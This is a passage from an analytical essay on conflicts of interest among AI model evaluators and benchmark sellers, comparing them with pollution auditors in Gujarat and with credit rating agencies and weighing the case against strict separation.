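These cases show ties between evaluators and AI companies, but they don't show that the ties changed any findings. Bak-Coleman is concerned with public trust as much as with actual bias, and trust can suffer whether or not the findings were biased. Bak-Coleman reports only one response from the forum's side. After the first post, people involved in the project pointed to AEF-1 itself.

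### Evaluators who need the company's permission

Evaluators who test unreleased models have little bargaining power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio received four and had to reduce the scope of its work. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

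METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it uses their products for free and works with their unreleased models. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more ordinary commercial conflict because it was already helping to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses when Anthropic chose it as its first embedded evaluator. Of the evaluators NPR describes, Accenture is most like a data seller that ranks its customers.

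Evaluators also differ in how freely they can publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of outside evaluator at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. This is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's stated practice of publishing its own reports where disclosure is appropriate. At the highest level, six METR employees have company laptops and office space and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also reports.

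Access of this kind hasn't prevented all criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. In a related report on how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

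Adan and colleagues studied the same dependence in twelve African evaluation projects. When evaluators designed a test but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access behind it, they never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the framework's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue testing without a provider's approval. The framework also usefully distinguishes grants from a provider's computing credits. It treats a grant as the evaluator's own money for as long as it lasts, but credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, since the provider can withdraw them.

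METR could lose its access to a developer's models after an unwelcome report. Data sellers such as Mercor don't need the developer's permission to test released models, which anyone can pay to use, but they could lose the developer as a customer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that only legal mandates would change the balance of power. The leading American developers have signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such state law in the US (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The effect of these measures will depend heavily on who counts as independent. A company that sells training data to the developer might qualify under a test like AEF-1's if it disclosed its sales, but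 it would not qualify under the forum's letter. The Illinois audit requirement applies to developers, so it wouldn't by itself change how a data seller runs a public leaderboard.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The strongest evidence on how evaluators are assigned and paid comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories there. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system of picking and paying their own auditors.

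For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors therefore missed at least 88% of violations. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to see honest reports.

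Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. But all four changes took effect together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

Those repeat measurements are the weakest part of the comparison with AI benchmarks. An engineer can determine whether the auditor lied by putting a probe in the same chimney. But a benchmark score can be accurate and still exaggerate ability, as in the office example, and repeating the test would only produce about the same score.

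The Gujarat auditors also knew that what they did was wrong, whereas supplying both the test and the training data can raise scores even when everyone is honest. The auditors didn't sell the factories anything that changed the readings. If a fund had paid an independent operator to run Mercor's benchmark, a model trained on Mercor's tasks would still have had an advantage. Payment by a third party removes the evaluator's reason to please the developer, but the fund also has to choose a test whose makers didn't supply the training data.

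Random assignment is easy with hundreds of factories and many auditors, but there are only a few leading AI developers. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. With so few evaluators, a developer would often know who was likely to test its next model.

### Credit ratings and the sale of a second service

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the 1970s the companies that issue the bonds have mostly paid. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from Moody's, which began charging issuers in 1970, with ratings from Standard & Poor's (S&P), which began in 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. Once S&P charged issuers too, the difference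 disappeared because S&P's ratings rose. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a stronger conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in high fees.

*Non-rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) is closer to coupling because it examines Indian rating agencies that also sold other services, such as consulting, to companies they rated. These agencies gave such customers higher ratings than agencies without such sales did, yet companies that bought the services defaulted more often than others with the same rating. Both differences grew with the amount paid. Companies weren't randomly assigned to buy services, but the extra defaults make it hard to argue that the ratings were higher because the agencies knew their customers better.

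Data sellers have different incentives from rating agencies. An issuer wants a high rating immediately, and an agency that refuses may lose the business. A data seller can profit from a low score too, because it helps sell training tasks. Mercor sells to most of the leading developers, so it can't rank every customer above the others, though it could raise all their scores together. Defaults eventually expose a bad rating, but no comparable event exposes an inflated benchmark score.

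Both studies still weaken the argument that reputation will keep data sellers honest. Rating agencies depend on investors' trust at least as much as Mercor depends on its readers' trust, yet they gave higher ratings when more money was at stake.

### The case against strict separation

Strict separation would exclude many of the people best able to write tests, because the people who make good benchmarks are often the same people who make good training tasks. Robin Bloomfield, whose consultancy checks the safety of complex systems, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it struggles to hire enough researchers even though it has money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

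Independent money is scarce, but not for every evaluator. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR raised $71 million in six months without taking any from the companies it evaluates or their employees. At the prices Heiner of Surge estimated for a demanding coding benchmark, that would pay for four and leave $11 million, about half of what it would cost to maintain all four for a year. But METR also needs the money for its other work, and few evaluators can raise as much. Over a similar period, Mercor earned about eight times that sum from AI developers.

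A ban could also remove useful tests. Mercor found and corrected the hedged answers on its own benchmark, and Datacurve exposed faulty graders on a rival's. Both had the staff and commercial reasons to do this work. If these companies had to stop publishing benchmarks, developers might rely more on their own private tests, which outsiders can't check.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with a relevant tie to a company discuss a medical guideline but not vote on recommendations affected by that tie, a rule Bak-Coleman cites. Benchmarks could use a similar compromise. A seller's accountants could propose expense claims and explain what good work looks like, while people who sell nothing to developers choose the claims, settle the rubric and grade the answers. This would keep much of the seller's expertise and cost less than building a test from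 scratch. But the accountants might propose only complete claims, so the people choosing them would also need money to commission incomplete claims and policy questions themselves.
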